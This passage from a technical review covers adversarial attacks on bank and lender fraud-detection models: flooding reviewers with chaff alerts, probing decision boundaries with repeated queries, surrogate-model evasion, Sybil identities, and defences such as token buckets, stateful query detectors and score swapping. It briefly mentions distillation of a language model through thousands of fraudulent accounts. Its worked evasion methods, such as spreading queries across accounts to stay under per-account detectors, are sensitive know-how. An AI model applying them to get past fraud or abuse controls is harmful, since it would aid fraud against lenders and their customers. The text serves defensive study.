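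Training is unlikely to remove the limit. *RADAMS* (2021) separates human weaknesses that short-term training can reduce, such as poor security awareness, from innate ones such as limited attention.

### Crying wolf without an attacker

Honest organisations can also produce excessive alerts. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled how banks report suspected money laundering to the government. In his model, which does not include a flooding attack, honest banks report too much because they fear fines.

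In the model, a bank that monitors a transaction gets a high or low signal of suspicion, which is sometimes wrong, and then decides whether to file a report. The government can't see the signal, so it decides how hard to investigate based only on whether the bank filed a report. It fines the bank if it proves money laundering in a transaction the bank did not report. There is no fine for reporting an innocent customer.

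A bank that sees a low signal will still report the transaction if

$$qIF>c$$

where $q$ is the probability of laundering despite the low signal, $I$ is the probability that the government uncovers laundering when there is no report, $F$ is the fine and $c$ is the cost of filing a report. Suppose that 1% of transactions are laundering and the signal is right 90% of the time, so $q$ is about 0.11%. If $I$ is 10% and a report costs €50, the bank will report everything once the fine exceeds about €446,000.

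If the fine is lower but still high enough to make monitoring worthwhile, the bank reports only transactions with high signals. These are 10.8% of transactions, and 8.3% of them are laundering. With a higher fine, the bank reports every transaction, and only 1% of those reports involve laundering, the same as if the government picked transactions at random. Prosecutions therefore rise as fines increase, then fall back to where they would be without any reports. Takáts recommended lower fines, possibly with a fee for each report.

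The American data he collected fit this explanation. Fines by FinCEN, the agency that receives the reports, rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The annual number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004, but money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999. But these are national totals, and much else changed in American law enforcement after the attacks of September 2001. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, used data on individual Italian banks and found that inspections led banks to file more reports. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, so stronger pressure doesn't always produce useless ones.

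A fraud team is in a better position than Takáts's government because it sees a score for each case, but it may have the same lopsided incentives. If a lender blames its fraud managers for missed frauds and never for needless alerts, they will tend to set the threshold low. If that raises ordinary alerts from 1,000 to 1,150 a day, the team has only 50 spare reviews, and an attacker needs a quarter as much chaff to use them up.

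### When the attacker anticipates the ranking

Ranking alerts by expected loss, the probability of fraud multiplied by the amount at stake, is an obvious way to use scarce reviews, but an attacker may be able to predict the ranking. Suppose that 200 of the lender's 1,000 ordinary alerts are for large loans, which the team reviews first, and that these include 40 of the 200 frauds. The attacker makes all 1,000 chaff applications look like requests for large loans. The resulting 1,200 large-loan alerts take up the team's entire capacity, so nobody reviews the 800 alerts for smaller loans, which include 160 frauds.

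Random sampling would have missed only 80 frauds, but some of those would have involved large loans. If unreviewed cases get approved and a large loan is worth more than six small ones, ranking still loses less money that day. That advantage may not last, because a fraudster who discovers that nobody reviews small loans can apply for many of them.

This can happen wherever alerts exceed the capacity to review them, even without a flood. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an American medical centre whose patient record system produced more than 30,000 alerts on a working day. It argues that ranking alerts by the harm of a violation is inadequate, because violators weigh their potential gain against the chance of an audit. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) makes the same objection to any fixed order, because a determined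 attacker can choose the attacks that defenders rarely investigate.

A simple game shows why randomisation helps. A fraudster can attempt one fraud a day, either a large one worth €10,000 or a small one worth €6,000. The team has time to review only one of the two types, and a review always stops the fraud. If the team always reviews the large type, the fraudster attempts a small fraud and gets €6,000. If it reviews the large type with probability $p$ and the small type otherwise, the fraudster expects $10{,}000(1-p)$ from a large fraud and $6{,}000p$ from a small one. These are equal at $p=0.625$, where the fraudster expects €3,750 from either. Knowing this probability doesn't help the fraudster unless they also know which type the team will review that day. Reviewing each type half the time would be less effective, because the fraudster would attempt large frauds and expect €5,000.

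Yan and colleagues extend this idea to many types of alert. The auditor draws an order of priority at random from a chosen set and limits the time spent on each type. Potential violators know these rules, but not which order was drawn, when they decide what to do. In one artificial example with four types and an average of 19 alerts in total, eight audits were enough to make the attackers' combined expected gain negative.

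That result depends on punishing violators who are caught. In the example, an undetected violation earns between 3.4 and 4.3 units, and a detected one loses 4. A hospital employee caught snooping in patient files can lose their job, but a fraudster loses little when a lender rejects one of a thousand Sybil identities. Without the penalty, and with the example's cost of 0.4 units per attempt, auditors would have to catch about 90% of violations to make them unprofitable.

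The limits on review time for each type of alert are more directly useful against chaff. If the lender in the flood example allows at most 400 reviews a day for large loans, it can review all 800 smaller cases and a third of the large ones. It misses about 27 frauds instead of 160, although the 27 are the expensive ones. An attacker who learns of the limit would move real frauds into the large-loan category, so the lender would have to keep adjusting how it divides its reviews.

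Tong and colleagues study a version of the problem that runs over many rounds. The attacker sees every alert, all past inspections and the defender's probabilities, and knows everything except which alerts the defender will inspect in the current round. It has a budget and can launch several attacks per round. They treat a group of attackers as one attacker with their combined budget, which is the safe assumption because coordination can only make things worse for the defender. To find a good defence, they repeatedly compute each side's best response to the other's current mix of strategies and add it to that side's options. The experiments discussed later include tests of such learned policies.

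Both models take the number of harmless alerts as given and estimate it from past records. Yan and colleagues argue that attackers would almost never manipulate this number, even in credit card applications, because doing so would cost much more than a few undetected attacks could earn. A flooding attack does manipulate it, so their argument holds only while fake applications are expensive. In their model, the chance of catching a violation is roughly the share of alerts of that type that the auditor can inspect, and every fake application that triggers such an alert lowers this share. Randomisation stops the attacker from finding a category that nobody checks, but it adds no reviews, so with 2,000 alerts and 1,200 reviews a day, 800 alerts still go unreviewed.

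## Experiments on probing fraud models with repeated queries

Attackers send queries to find the model's decision boundary, which separates the applications the lender approves from those it refuses or investigates. An attacker who can find out what the model accepts doesn't need to overload the reviewers.

### What an answer gives away

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who states an income of €20,000 and approves an otherwise identical one who states €60,000. The decision changes somewhere in between. An attacker who submits an application at €40,000 learns which half of the range contains that point, and each further query halves the range again. After 12 such queries, the attacker knows the boundary to within €10.

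A numeric score reveals more than a decision because it can change when the decision doesn't. If the score falls from 0.62 to 0.58 when the stated income rises, the attacker learns that a higher income helps, even though the lender would review both applications. For a simple model that adds up 20 weighted features and converts the sum to a score by a known formula, an attacker could work out all the weights from 21 scores. With only approvals and refusals, the attacker would have to find 20 separate points on the boundary between them, which takes about 240 queries at 12 per point. Most fraud models are more complicated and would take more queries. Lunghi and colleagues list attacks that need scores and attacks that need only decisions, and they consider the decision-only setting the most realistic for many online services.

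Delayed answers slow the attacker down. If each answer takes a week, 12 queries in a row take 12 weeks, and the lender may retrain its model in the meantime. But an attacker with many accounts can send several queries at once. If they space $k$ queries evenly across the range, the answers narrow it to $1/(k+1)$ of its previous size. The table shows different ways to reach a precision of €10.

| Rounds | Queries per round | Total queries | Time at one week per answer |
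|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 12 weeks |
| 3 | 15 | 45 | 3 weeks |
| 2 | 63 | 126 | 2 weeks |
| 1 | 4,095 | 4,095 | 1 week |

An attacker can therefore make up for delay by sending more queries, and needs only about ten times as many to finish in two weeks instead of twelve.

A delayed answer is also harder to interpret, because an investigator may have overruled the model. But the delay itself can reveal the range of the model's score. At the lender with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, an instant approval means a score below 0.5, an instant refusal means a score above 0.9, and a wait means a score in between.

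### Practising on a copy

In most of the early experiments with bank data, the attacker trained a substitute model, or surrogate, on similar transactions and tested frauds on it instead of querying the bank. This often works because inputs that fool one model tend to fool others trained for the same task. The attacker can query a surrogate millions of times, and the bank sees only the final attempt.

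In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a tool that disguises frauds as normal behaviour and tested it on data from one of the largest Italian banks. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues studied attacks with surrogate models. Their attacker had a set of old transactions, could make payments from a victim's account, and adjusted details such as the amount and time until the surrogate accepted the payment. On two real bank datasets, the attacks evaded detection 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the detector. Knowing more about the detector helped little unless the attacker knew everything about it, so a bank probably gains little by keeping only some of the details secret.

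However, these attackers also needed to see the victim's past transactions, for example by infecting the victim's device with malware. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is much harder than stealing or cloning a card, and that it limits how many such attacks anyone can carry out.

Another obstacle is the lack of labelled data, since outsiders rarely have many transactions that a bank has marked as fraud. *Black-Box Attack-Based Security Evaluation Framework for Credit Card Fraud Detection Models* (2023), published in the *INFORMS Journal on Computing*, combines surrogates with semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled records and many unlabelled ones. It also proposes an index for comparing how well card-fraud models withstand such attacks.

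The quality of the surrogate may matter more than the sophistication of the attack. *AdvBench*, Biarese's master's thesis from Milan, compared attacks that use only a surrogate's decisions with attacks that use its gradients, the rates at which its output changes with each feature. The decision-based attacks were much more effective against five types of bank model, except when the attacker knew everything about the target. Biarese attributes the difference to a less precise surrogate in the gradient-based attacks.

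Attacks can also work much better in the laboratory than against a real system. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, trained a model made of many small decision trees on the German Credit dataset of 1,000 loan applications. They tried to get 82 rejected applications accepted without changing the applicant's age, credit history or two other fields. Standard attack software failed every time because it stopped searching when the score fell below 0.5, and the model's threshold was 0.192. After the researchers corrected this, three methods succeeded on all 82 applications. In one case they only had to change the status of the applicant's checking account, which a real bank could often verify. The researchers do not report how many queries the attacks took.

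They also built a surrogate for an undisclosed fraud-detection system in commercial use and submitted 44 modified frauds to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower score than the original version, but accepted only 6, or 13.6%, without a human check. With so few attempts, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 27%. Even a low success rate may be enough for an attacker who can make many attempts. If each attempt had an independent 13.6% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 77%. In practice the attempts may not be independent, because one failure can make the system more likely to flag the next attempt.

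An attacker with access to many accounts can also choose the easiest victims. Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues (2023) studied this in *FRAUDability*, using more than three million transactions by over 500,000 users of an e-commerce platform. Their detector was a neural network that looked for unusual sequences of ten transactions. They inserted artificial frauds into users' histories, measured how much money a surrogate detector let through, and trained another model to predict this amount from a user's past behaviour.

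With randomly chosen frauds, an attacker who used these predictions to pick victims stole 166% more than one who picked them at random. With carefully crafted frauds the gain was only 30%, perhaps because 92–98% of those went undetected, leaving less room for improvement. These figures come from the paper's introduction, while its abstract gives a single gain of 54%. The surrogate and the real detector had the same design, which probably helped the attacker. The number of accounts matters here for selecting targets, not for learning where the boundary is.

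### Why image attacks transfer poorly

Many of these attack algorithms come from research on images, where an attacker can change any pixel and test thousands of versions with almost no effort. A card fraudster can choose the amount and time of a payment but not the card's history. Since aggregated features depend on that history, the model may accept a payment on one card and block the same payment on another.

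Card fraud also has no separate testing phase, as Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues point out, so the attacker may lose a card with every query. Searching near the decision boundary is especially wasteful because about half of the queries are classified as fraud. A search with 1,000 queries would use up about 500 stolen cards, or €7,500 at a hypothetical €15 per card.

Image attacks also keep their changes small so that people won't notice them. A fraudster who gets past the model usually doesn't need to do this, because investigators see only the most suspicious payments. In another paper on card fraud, Lunghi found that a naive attack with random samples outperformed every existing method tested under these conditions.

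The fields in a record must also be consistent. For example, a loan of €5,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of €166.07, so a lender can reject a record that gives €150. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such rules matter by attacking a neural network trained on loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. It assumed that the attacker knew the network's parameters. When the attack ignored the rules, it changed the model's decision on an average of only 3.7 valid records, out of about 26,800. When it corrected the instalment after every step and altered only fields that a borrower could influence, it changed the decision on 2,832. Some of these were good loans that the model started to flag, which would not help a fraudster.

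On IEEE-CIS, a dataset of online card payments, restricting the attacker had the opposite effect. An attack that followed the rules changed 94 decisions, but only 4 when it was limited to fields an attacker might realistically control. Zeng and colleagues explain that the Lending Club model relied on information that borrowers supply, while the IEEE-CIS model relied mostly on fields outside the attacker's control. The share of a model's information that comes from the applicant may therefore be a better guide to its vulnerability than how well it resists unrestricted attacks.

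They also compared attacks on a tree-based model, using PR-AUC, a measure of precision across all thresholds. On the Lending Club data, random scores would get about 0.20 and perfect scores would get 1. An attack that used the model's scores reduced its PR-AUC to 0.179, and one that used only its decisions reduced it to 0.185. Hiding the scores may therefore not protect a model against a persistent attacker. But the 0.185 figure comes from a single run, neither attack followed the validity rules, and the comparison does not account for the number of queries. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) reports that another attack using only decisions succeeded more than 95% of the time against every type of model tested on card-approval data.

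Lenders can make their models more robust by including attacked records in the training data. In FraudBench, this raised the neural network's PR-AUC on Lending Club under the realistic attack from 0.105 to 0.316, slightly above the ordinary network's 0.308 without an attack. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) also found large improvements on peer-to-peer loans, but mainly when the model was tested against the same kind of attack it was trained on.

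### Learning from accepted and blocked frauds

Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues designed an attack for card fraud that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. For each card, the program receives some fixed features, chooses the values that a fraudster controls, and then receives only the system's decision to accept or block the payment. The attack needs no surrogate or earlier data. The target system combined a model with a rule that rejected transactions with extreme values. The table gives the average success rate in simulated card payments, counted from the first attempt. A random forest combines the votes of many decision trees.

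| What the attacker controls | Model | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All features | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| All features | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Only the transaction's own features, with card and terminal histories unknown | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Only the transaction's own features, with card and terminal histories unknown | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% |

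These averages include the early failures, so they understate how much the attacker learns. In the first row, 45 of the first 300 frauds (15%) succeeded, compared with about 88% of the last 3,000. If the system blocked a card whenever it blocked a payment, the attacker would still have lost about 1,000 cards.

Thousands of attempts barely helped against the random forest when the attacker did not know the histories, but the neural network was vulnerable almost immediately. The gap was smaller on real European card payments from 2013. With a quarter of the features fixed and half unknown, the average success rate against the random forest rose from 46% after 300 attempts to 64% after 4,000. Lunghi and colleagues' 2023 paper had left open how many cards an attacker would need. The new results suggest that a few hundred could be enough against some models, but 4,000 would be too few against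 others.

The experiment makes several assumptions that help the attacker. Every attempt gets an immediate and final answer, and the model never retrains. Attempts also don't affect each other. In a real burst of 4,000 frauds, the earlier ones could raise the terminals' fraud counts and make the later ones look more suspicious. The datasets contain equal numbers of frauds and genuine payments, although real fraud is rare. The program also gets the same reward for every accepted fraud, whatever the amount, so a high success rate does not necessarily mean a high profit. However, the researchers did not tune the attack to each dataset, and a more careful attacker might do better.

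### Does economic stress make attacks worse?

Baviskar (2025), an independent researcher, claims in the preprint *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* that attacks degrade financial models almost twice as much under economic stress. Baviskar used the VIX, an index of expected volatility in the American stock market, to divide Lending Club loans from 2014 and 2015 into a "calm" group (VIX below 15) and a "stress" group (VIX above 20). The United States was not in recession in either year, so "stress" here means turbulent markets, not an economic crisis.

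Baviskar trained a separate tree-based model for each group and applied the same attack to 2,000 test records from each. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen good borrower. The attack lowered it from 1.000 to 0.955 in the calm group and to 0.912 in the stress group, a drop 1.97 times as large.

Other measures do not show this difference. Accuracy fell by 40 percentage points in the calm group and 38 in the stress group, and expected loss rose by 213% and 198%. Baviskar calculated expected loss from the model's own predictions, so the increase means the model predicted more defaults, not that a lender lost more money. Baviskar also reports that, at one threshold, the rate of missed defaults rose almost three times as much in the stress group, but the increase was about 15 missed defaults, compared with 5 in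 the calm group.

The AUROC of 1.000 before the attack is a more serious problem. Defaults are hard to predict, and the FraudBench network did only moderately better than chance on loans from the same lender. A perfect score suggests that some features revealed the outcome, for example by recording payments made after the loan was granted. If so, the result may not apply to a model that a lender could use on new applications. The two groups also had different models and different amounts of data, so the larger drop could have causes unrelated to the economy.

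The result did not depend on the number of inputs. Baviskar altered each test record separately and did not vary the number of records or senders. Estimating the gradients required evaluating the model repeatedly, but Baviskar had direct access to it and did not have to send queries to a lender.

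## Experiments on rate limits and query monitoring

A lender can cap the number of requests each customer sends. It can also compare incoming requests and look for groups that probably come from one sender. Caps are simpler, but an attacker with enough accounts can stay below them. Comparison can work even when each account sends only a few requests, as long as the attacker's requests resemble each other more than honest customers' requests do.

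### Token buckets

Many services enforce rate limits with an algorithm called a token bucket. Each account has a balance of tokens, and every request costs one. Suppose that an account starts with 5 tokens, earns 20 a day (one every 72 minutes) and can never hold more than 5. When a request arrives, the system does the following:

1. It adds the tokens that the account has earned since its last request, up to the maximum of 5.
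2. If the balance is at least 1, it subtracts a token and accepts the request.
3. Otherwise, it refuses the request or makes it wait.

An account that holds at most $C$ tokens and gains $r$ tokens a day can send at most $C+rt$ requests in $t$ days. Here the limit is 25 requests on the first day and 20 more for each further day. The stored tokens allow for bursts from honest customers, such as someone who mistypes a card number and tries again. But 500 accounts with full balances can send 2,500 requests within a minute, so limits on individual accounts do little to protect the servers from a coordinated burst.

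A limit on total requests from all customers would protect the servers but also turn honest customers away. Suppose the limit is 12,000 requests a day, and 10,000 honest requests arrive evenly mixed with 10,000 from an attacker. The system would accept 60% of each and refuse 4,000 honest requests, which may be the attacker's goal.

The system can keep a separate bucket for anything it can identify in a request.

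| Limit per | Works against | Doesn't work against | Honest people who may reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Many queries from one account | Many accounts | A small firm paying a lot of invoices |
| Device | Many accounts on one laptop | Many devices | Families and library users |
| Network address | Many devices behind one connection | Many rented or hijacked connections | Students in a hall of residence |
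| Card | Repeated attempts with one card | One attempt with each of many cards | Someone who keeps mistyping the security code |
| Merchant | Many stolen cards tested at one shop | Tests spread over many shops | Everyone who shops there during a sale |

Card networks also have their own monitoring rules for merchants, which a later section covers.

A request usually has to pass several of these limits. If an attacker has $n_k$ identifiers of type $k$, and each allows $q_k$ queries a day, the most they can send in a day is

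$$\min_k\, n_kq_k$$

An attacker with 500 accounts, each limited to 20 queries a day, can send 10,000 queries a day. If the attacker has only 50 devices and each device is limited to 40 queries a day, the total falls to 2,000. Adding a limit therefore helps only if it covers something the attacker has less of.

### What an identity costs

For a single type of limit, the time an attacker needs is

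$$\text{days}=\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{identities}\times\text{daily quota}}$$

If each identity is limited to 20 queries a day, an attack with 20,000 queries takes 1,000 identity-days, such as 500 identities for two days or 50 identities for 20 days. The table adds hypothetical prices per identity.

| Time available | Identities needed | Cost at €2 each | Cost at €50 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1,000 | €2,000 | €50,000 |
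| 2 days | 500 | €1,000 | €25,000 |
| 20 days | 50 | €100 | €2,500 |

Attackers who can wait pay much less, unless the lender retrains its model or discovers them in the meantime. Some attacks also need far fewer queries. The earlier search for the income at which a lender changes its decision took 126 queries in two rounds of 63. At 20 queries a day per account, four accounts would be enough to complete each round in a day.

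Quotas can be much stricter for loans than for card payments, because few honest people apply for more than one loan a month. With a quota of one application per month, 20,000 monthly queries would take 20,000 identities. The same quota makes chaff more expensive. In the example with 50 investigators, an attacker could use up the spare capacity with 200 applications a day if the model flagged all of them. Keeping this up for 30 days would take 6,000 identities, or €12,000 at €2 each. That is expensive for a vandal, but a fraudster might think it worth paying if he expects the lender to approve €5,000 loans without review.

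All these calculations treat the number of identities as something the attacker buys. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002), which gave Sybil identities their name, explains why it is hard to limit that number. Douceur studied computer networks with no central authority to verify identities. The computers can test each other with puzzles, on the assumption that one machine can't do the work of many. But a participant with 500 times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as 500 participants, and if the tests don't all take place at the same time, it can pass as any number of them.

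A bank is better placed because it can ask for government-issued documents. The attacker then needs stolen or forged ones, which makes each identity considerably more expensive but doesn't limit how many the attacker can buy.

In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) draws on Google's experience with spam and abuse to recommend limits on addresses and accounts. He attributes much of the growth of black markets in accounts and network addresses to the widespread use of such limits. He gives no prices, so the paper supports the idea that limits create a cost, but not any particular figure in the table.

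In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three competing AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its language model, which they used to train their own. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, so a quota of 20 a day per account would have allowed the same collection in a little over a month. Opening a bank account is harder than opening a chatbot account, and few fraudsters have the budget of an AI company, but the case shows that an attacker can spread millions of queries over thousands of accounts.

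### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Stateful detection systems record past queries and look for new ones that are suspiciously similar. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) built one for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to stop attackers who start from a chosen picture and search for a nearly identical one that the classifier gets wrong, which usually takes thousands of similar queries.

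Chen and colleagues' detector uses a neural network to turn each image into a list of 256 numbers. They trained the network so that an image and a slightly rotated or brightened copy get similar lists. For each new query, the detector finds the 50 most similar earlier queries from the same account and averages their distances from the new one. If the average is below a threshold, the system closes the account. They set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

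The experiments measured how often the detector caught an attack before it succeeded, because the attacker loses an account with each detection. In some tests, the attacker disguised the queries to make them look less alike to the detector.

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Average detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how the model responds to small changes | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
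| The same, with disguised queries | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Follow the decision boundary | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| The same, with disguised queries | 61% | 34,200 | 240 |
| Train a surrogate around the chosen picture | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

Without disguise, both attacks got about 51 queries out of each account, because the detector needs 50 earlier queries to compare with and clears the history after each detection. In effect, each account has a small lifetime quota of similar queries. Chen and colleagues considered the disguised attack with 97 detections the most effective. At €2 an account, 97 accounts cost €194, so the protection still depends mostly on the price of an identity.

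They also considered an attacker who has only one account and pauses whenever the next query would trigger a detection. If the system remembers queries for 100 hours, 97 such pauses take more than a year.

Keeping a separate history for each account is a serious weakness against a coordinated group. The group could spread an attack of 14,720 queries across about 295 accounts so that none makes more than 50. It would otherwise lose roughly that many accounts, but this way it keeps them all and can reuse them once their histories expire.

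Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, avoided this problem by comparing queries from all accounts. To do so quickly, their system reduces each image to a compact fingerprint:

1. It rounds the pixel values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. It lines up the values and takes every run of 20 neighbouring ones (50 in some of the tests). A small colour image has 3,072 values and 3,053 such runs.
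3. It converts each run to a hash, a short code that comes out the same for identical runs and completely different if anything changes. A secret random number goes into the calculation, so outsiders can't predict the codes.
4. It keeps 50 of the codes as the fingerprint.
5. It flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than 25 codes with any stored fingerprint.

A small change to an image affects only a few runs, so most of the fingerprint stays the same. Fingerprints for a million queries take up about 2 gigabytes.

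Li and colleagues tested the system with five types of attack on four image-recognition tasks. It detected every attack before the attack finished. It first detected four of the attack types after 2 to 7 queries on average, and the fifth after 19 to 48. When the system rejected every query it flagged, none of the attacks succeeded within 100,000 queries. It flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images. On one task, the researchers also tested the detector by Chen and colleagues against an attacker who continued after each detection. That detector flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, and 78% to 100% of the attacks succeeded.

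The system can't store fingerprints forever, so Li and colleagues suggested deleting them about once a day. An attacker could wait for each deletion before continuing, but the fastest attack the researchers tested would have taken about three years at that pace.

These results overstated how well such defences work against attackers who know about them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) showed that attacks adapted to the defences can succeed again.

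### The price of catching more attacks

Detectors of this kind flag a query if it is closer than a distance $\tau$ to an earlier one. A larger $\tau$ catches more attack queries, but also more legitimate queries that are similar to each other. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, proved a limit on how well any choice of $\tau$ can do.

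Let $M$ be the average distance between two honest queries, and $\alpha$ the probability that two honest queries are within $\tau$ of each other, which would be a false positive. At most a fraction $M/\tau$ of honest pairs can be further apart than $\tau$, since otherwise the average distance would be greater than $M$. This fraction is $1-\alpha$, so $\tau$ can be at most $M/(1-\alpha)$. If the attacker changes a query by a random amount $\delta$ and the fingerprints preserve distances exactly, the chance of detection is therefore at most

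$$P\left(\|\delta\|\le\frac{M}{1-\alpha}\right)$$

Fingerprints that stretch some distances more than others add a factor to the right-hand side. The limit is large when honest queries differ greatly, as photographs usually do. When they are all alike, $M$ is small, and even a modest change can move an attack query out of range. In practice $\tau$ usually has to be well below this maximum, because the most similar honest pairs, not average ones, cause false positives.

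Hooda and colleagues checked the trade-off between detection and false positives on two collections of a million images each, using the fingerprints from Blacklight and another defence. Higher detection rates always came with more false positives. Larger changes by the attacker made the trade-off worse for the defender but also gave the attacker less useful information about the model.

In this proof, $\alpha$ applies to a single pair of queries, but a real detector compares each query with every query it has stored. Suppose two honest queries match with a probability of one in a million. If the detector compares a new honest query with 100 earlier ones from the same account, the chance of a false match is 0.01%. If it compares the query with 100,000 from all accounts, the chance is about 9.5%, assuming matches are independent. A lender needs the wider comparison to find Sybil identities,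 but it also makes more honest customers look suspicious.

*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) criticises comparing individual queries because honest ones can be unexpectedly similar. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) makes a related argument that language-model services can't keep wrongful refusals rare and also protect robustly against persistent attackers unless they have a reliable way to link identities or some other independent signal.

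The order of a model's scores may help reveal an attack. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, group similar queries, using a looser standard of similarity than earlier detectors, and then test whether the scores within a group depend on the scores before them. An attacker chooses each query based on previous answers, so the scores tend to drift in some direction. Security camera images may be just as similar to one another, but their scores should not show this pattern.

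Lee and colleagues hid attack queries among 7,000 honest ones, 2,000 of which were camera pictures. With its recommended settings, Blacklight flagged 31% of honest queries in one set of tests and 42% in another, mostly because of the camera pictures. These rates are hundreds of times the rate Li and colleagues measured with unrelated images. After the researchers tuned Blacklight to avoid false positives, it found only 67% and 54% of the attack queries. The new detector found practically all of them and wrongly flagged 0% and 6% of honest queries.

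An attacker might also send chaff, many harmless variations of one image, to overwhelm a detector that looks only for similarity. In a separate test, Blacklight flagged every such sequence, while the two-step detector flagged none. A fraud team could use the same two-step approach so that an alert about similar applications reaches investigators only if there is a further sign of probing.

### Do transactions work like images?

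All these detection experiments used images, so their success rates can't be applied to fraud models. Two unrelated photographs almost never match, because even a small image has thousands of values, whereas a payment has far fewer fields and legitimate payments are often nearly identical. When a popular concert goes on sale, thousands of people may pay the same €80 to the same ticket seller within ten minutes. By Hooda and colleagues' reasoning, it is hardest to combine a high detection rate with few false positives on this type of traffic.

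Fraudsters may also have less need to send similar queries. The image attacks have to end up close to a chosen picture, so the attacker must search around it. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker who would accept any misclassified image could just try ordinary ones. This would take about 13 attempts against a classifier that is 92% accurate. A card thief is often closer to this situation, since any fraud that gets through will do. Lunghi's finding that random samples beat the existing attack methods on card fraud is consistent with this. Monitoring systems also cannot detect practice on a surrogate model.

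The order of scores may be less informative too. An honest applicant who is refused €10,000 may ask for €8,000 and then €6,000, so their scores also drift. An attacker who plans a batch of queries in advance, like the 63 simultaneous applications in the earlier example, does not choose each query in response to the last, so the test by Lee and colleagues would have less to detect.

Loan applications are a more promising case than card payments. Honest applicants rarely share a phone number or bank account with strangers, so a fingerprint made from these fields would produce few false matches. But an attacker with good Sybil identities uses a different phone number and bank account each time, and the lender can then compare only the content of the applications, such as employer, income and loan size.

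Suppose the lender groups its applications by similar content into 1,000 groups, each of which normally receives an average of 3 a week. If applications arrive independently, about 12 groups will receive 8 or more in any week by chance. A group with 40 would clearly stand out. But if an attacker adds 5 applications to every group, the typical group receives 8, which is not extraordinary for one group. The weekly total, however, rises from about 3,000 to 8,000, which is very easy to notice.

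The lender would then know that it was under attack but not which 5,000 applications to discard. Lee and colleagues treat detecting an attack in a stream of queries and identifying the queries that belong to it as separate tasks. Detection may be enough against probing, because the lender can stop giving informative answers for a while. If the attack is chaff, the lender also needs to identify the queries, or its investigators still have to read everything.

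### Responses other than blocking

Li and colleagues compared three responses to a flagged query. Closing the account severely punishes honest customers when the detector is wrong, and an attacker with Sybil identities continues from another account. Returning misleading answers takes more work and could accidentally give the attacker a correct one. Li and colleagues chose to reject the query and leave the account open, which does not require the defender to find all the Sybil identities. A user of an image service loses one query to a false positive, but a bank customer may be unable to pay for petrol.

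A service can also make each request take more time or money. Bursztein mentions websites that show users a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for software, if they post too often. If an additional check takes €0.10 worth of time or money, a customer submitting one application barely notices, but an attacker sending 20,000 queries spends the equivalent of €2,000. The check is less of a deterrent if the attacker's software can pass it for a fraction of a cent.

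Bursztein also recommends giving as little feedback as possible and delaying it. The earlier experiments suggest that this slows attackers without stopping them, since they can send more queries at once and can attack some models using only their decisions. It also makes it harder for honest applicants to correct mistakes, because someone who gets a refusal with no explanation three weeks later won't find out that they mistyped their income.

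Delaying account closure may be more useful for hiding the defence. If a system closes an account immediately, the attacker learns which query triggered the detector. Chen and colleagues proposed closing accounts only at preset points, such as after 55, 61 or 67 queries. They calculated that this would give the attacker at most 10% more queries per account, so the best attack would need 88 accounts instead of 97.

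FICO, an American company whose Falcon system scores card payments for banks, has patented a way to give false scores to attackers who probe a fraud model. Unlike most work in this literature, *Fraud Score Manipulation in Self-Defense of Adversarial Artificial Intelligence Learning* (Zoldi and Liu, 2021) concerns a fraud model and starts from the volume of queries. The patented system looks for abnormal numbers of transactions per minute, hour or day, including from a single postal code or network address. It can also look for improbable combinations of data, which may be fabricated.

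In the patent's example, Falcon scores start at 0 and the bank acts on those above 950. The system picks random transactions with scores from 940 to 950 and swaps their scores with those of transactions scoring from 0 to 10. It does the same for 930 to 940 and 10 to 20, and so on towards the middle. Swapping keeps the number of transactions in each band the same, and the bank's decisions do not change because none of these swaps crosses the threshold. If the system detects an attack, it can also swap scores across the threshold, while the bank's case-management software still receives the original scores.

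To test the method, Zoldi and Liu trained a surrogate on a million real card transactions and their Falcon scores. They assumed that a fraudster would attempt the frauds that the surrogate scored between 930 and 950, just below the threshold. The table shows how many of these got past the real model.

| Scores from 940 to 950 that the system altered | Frauds that got through | Share of the money that got through |
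|---|---|---|
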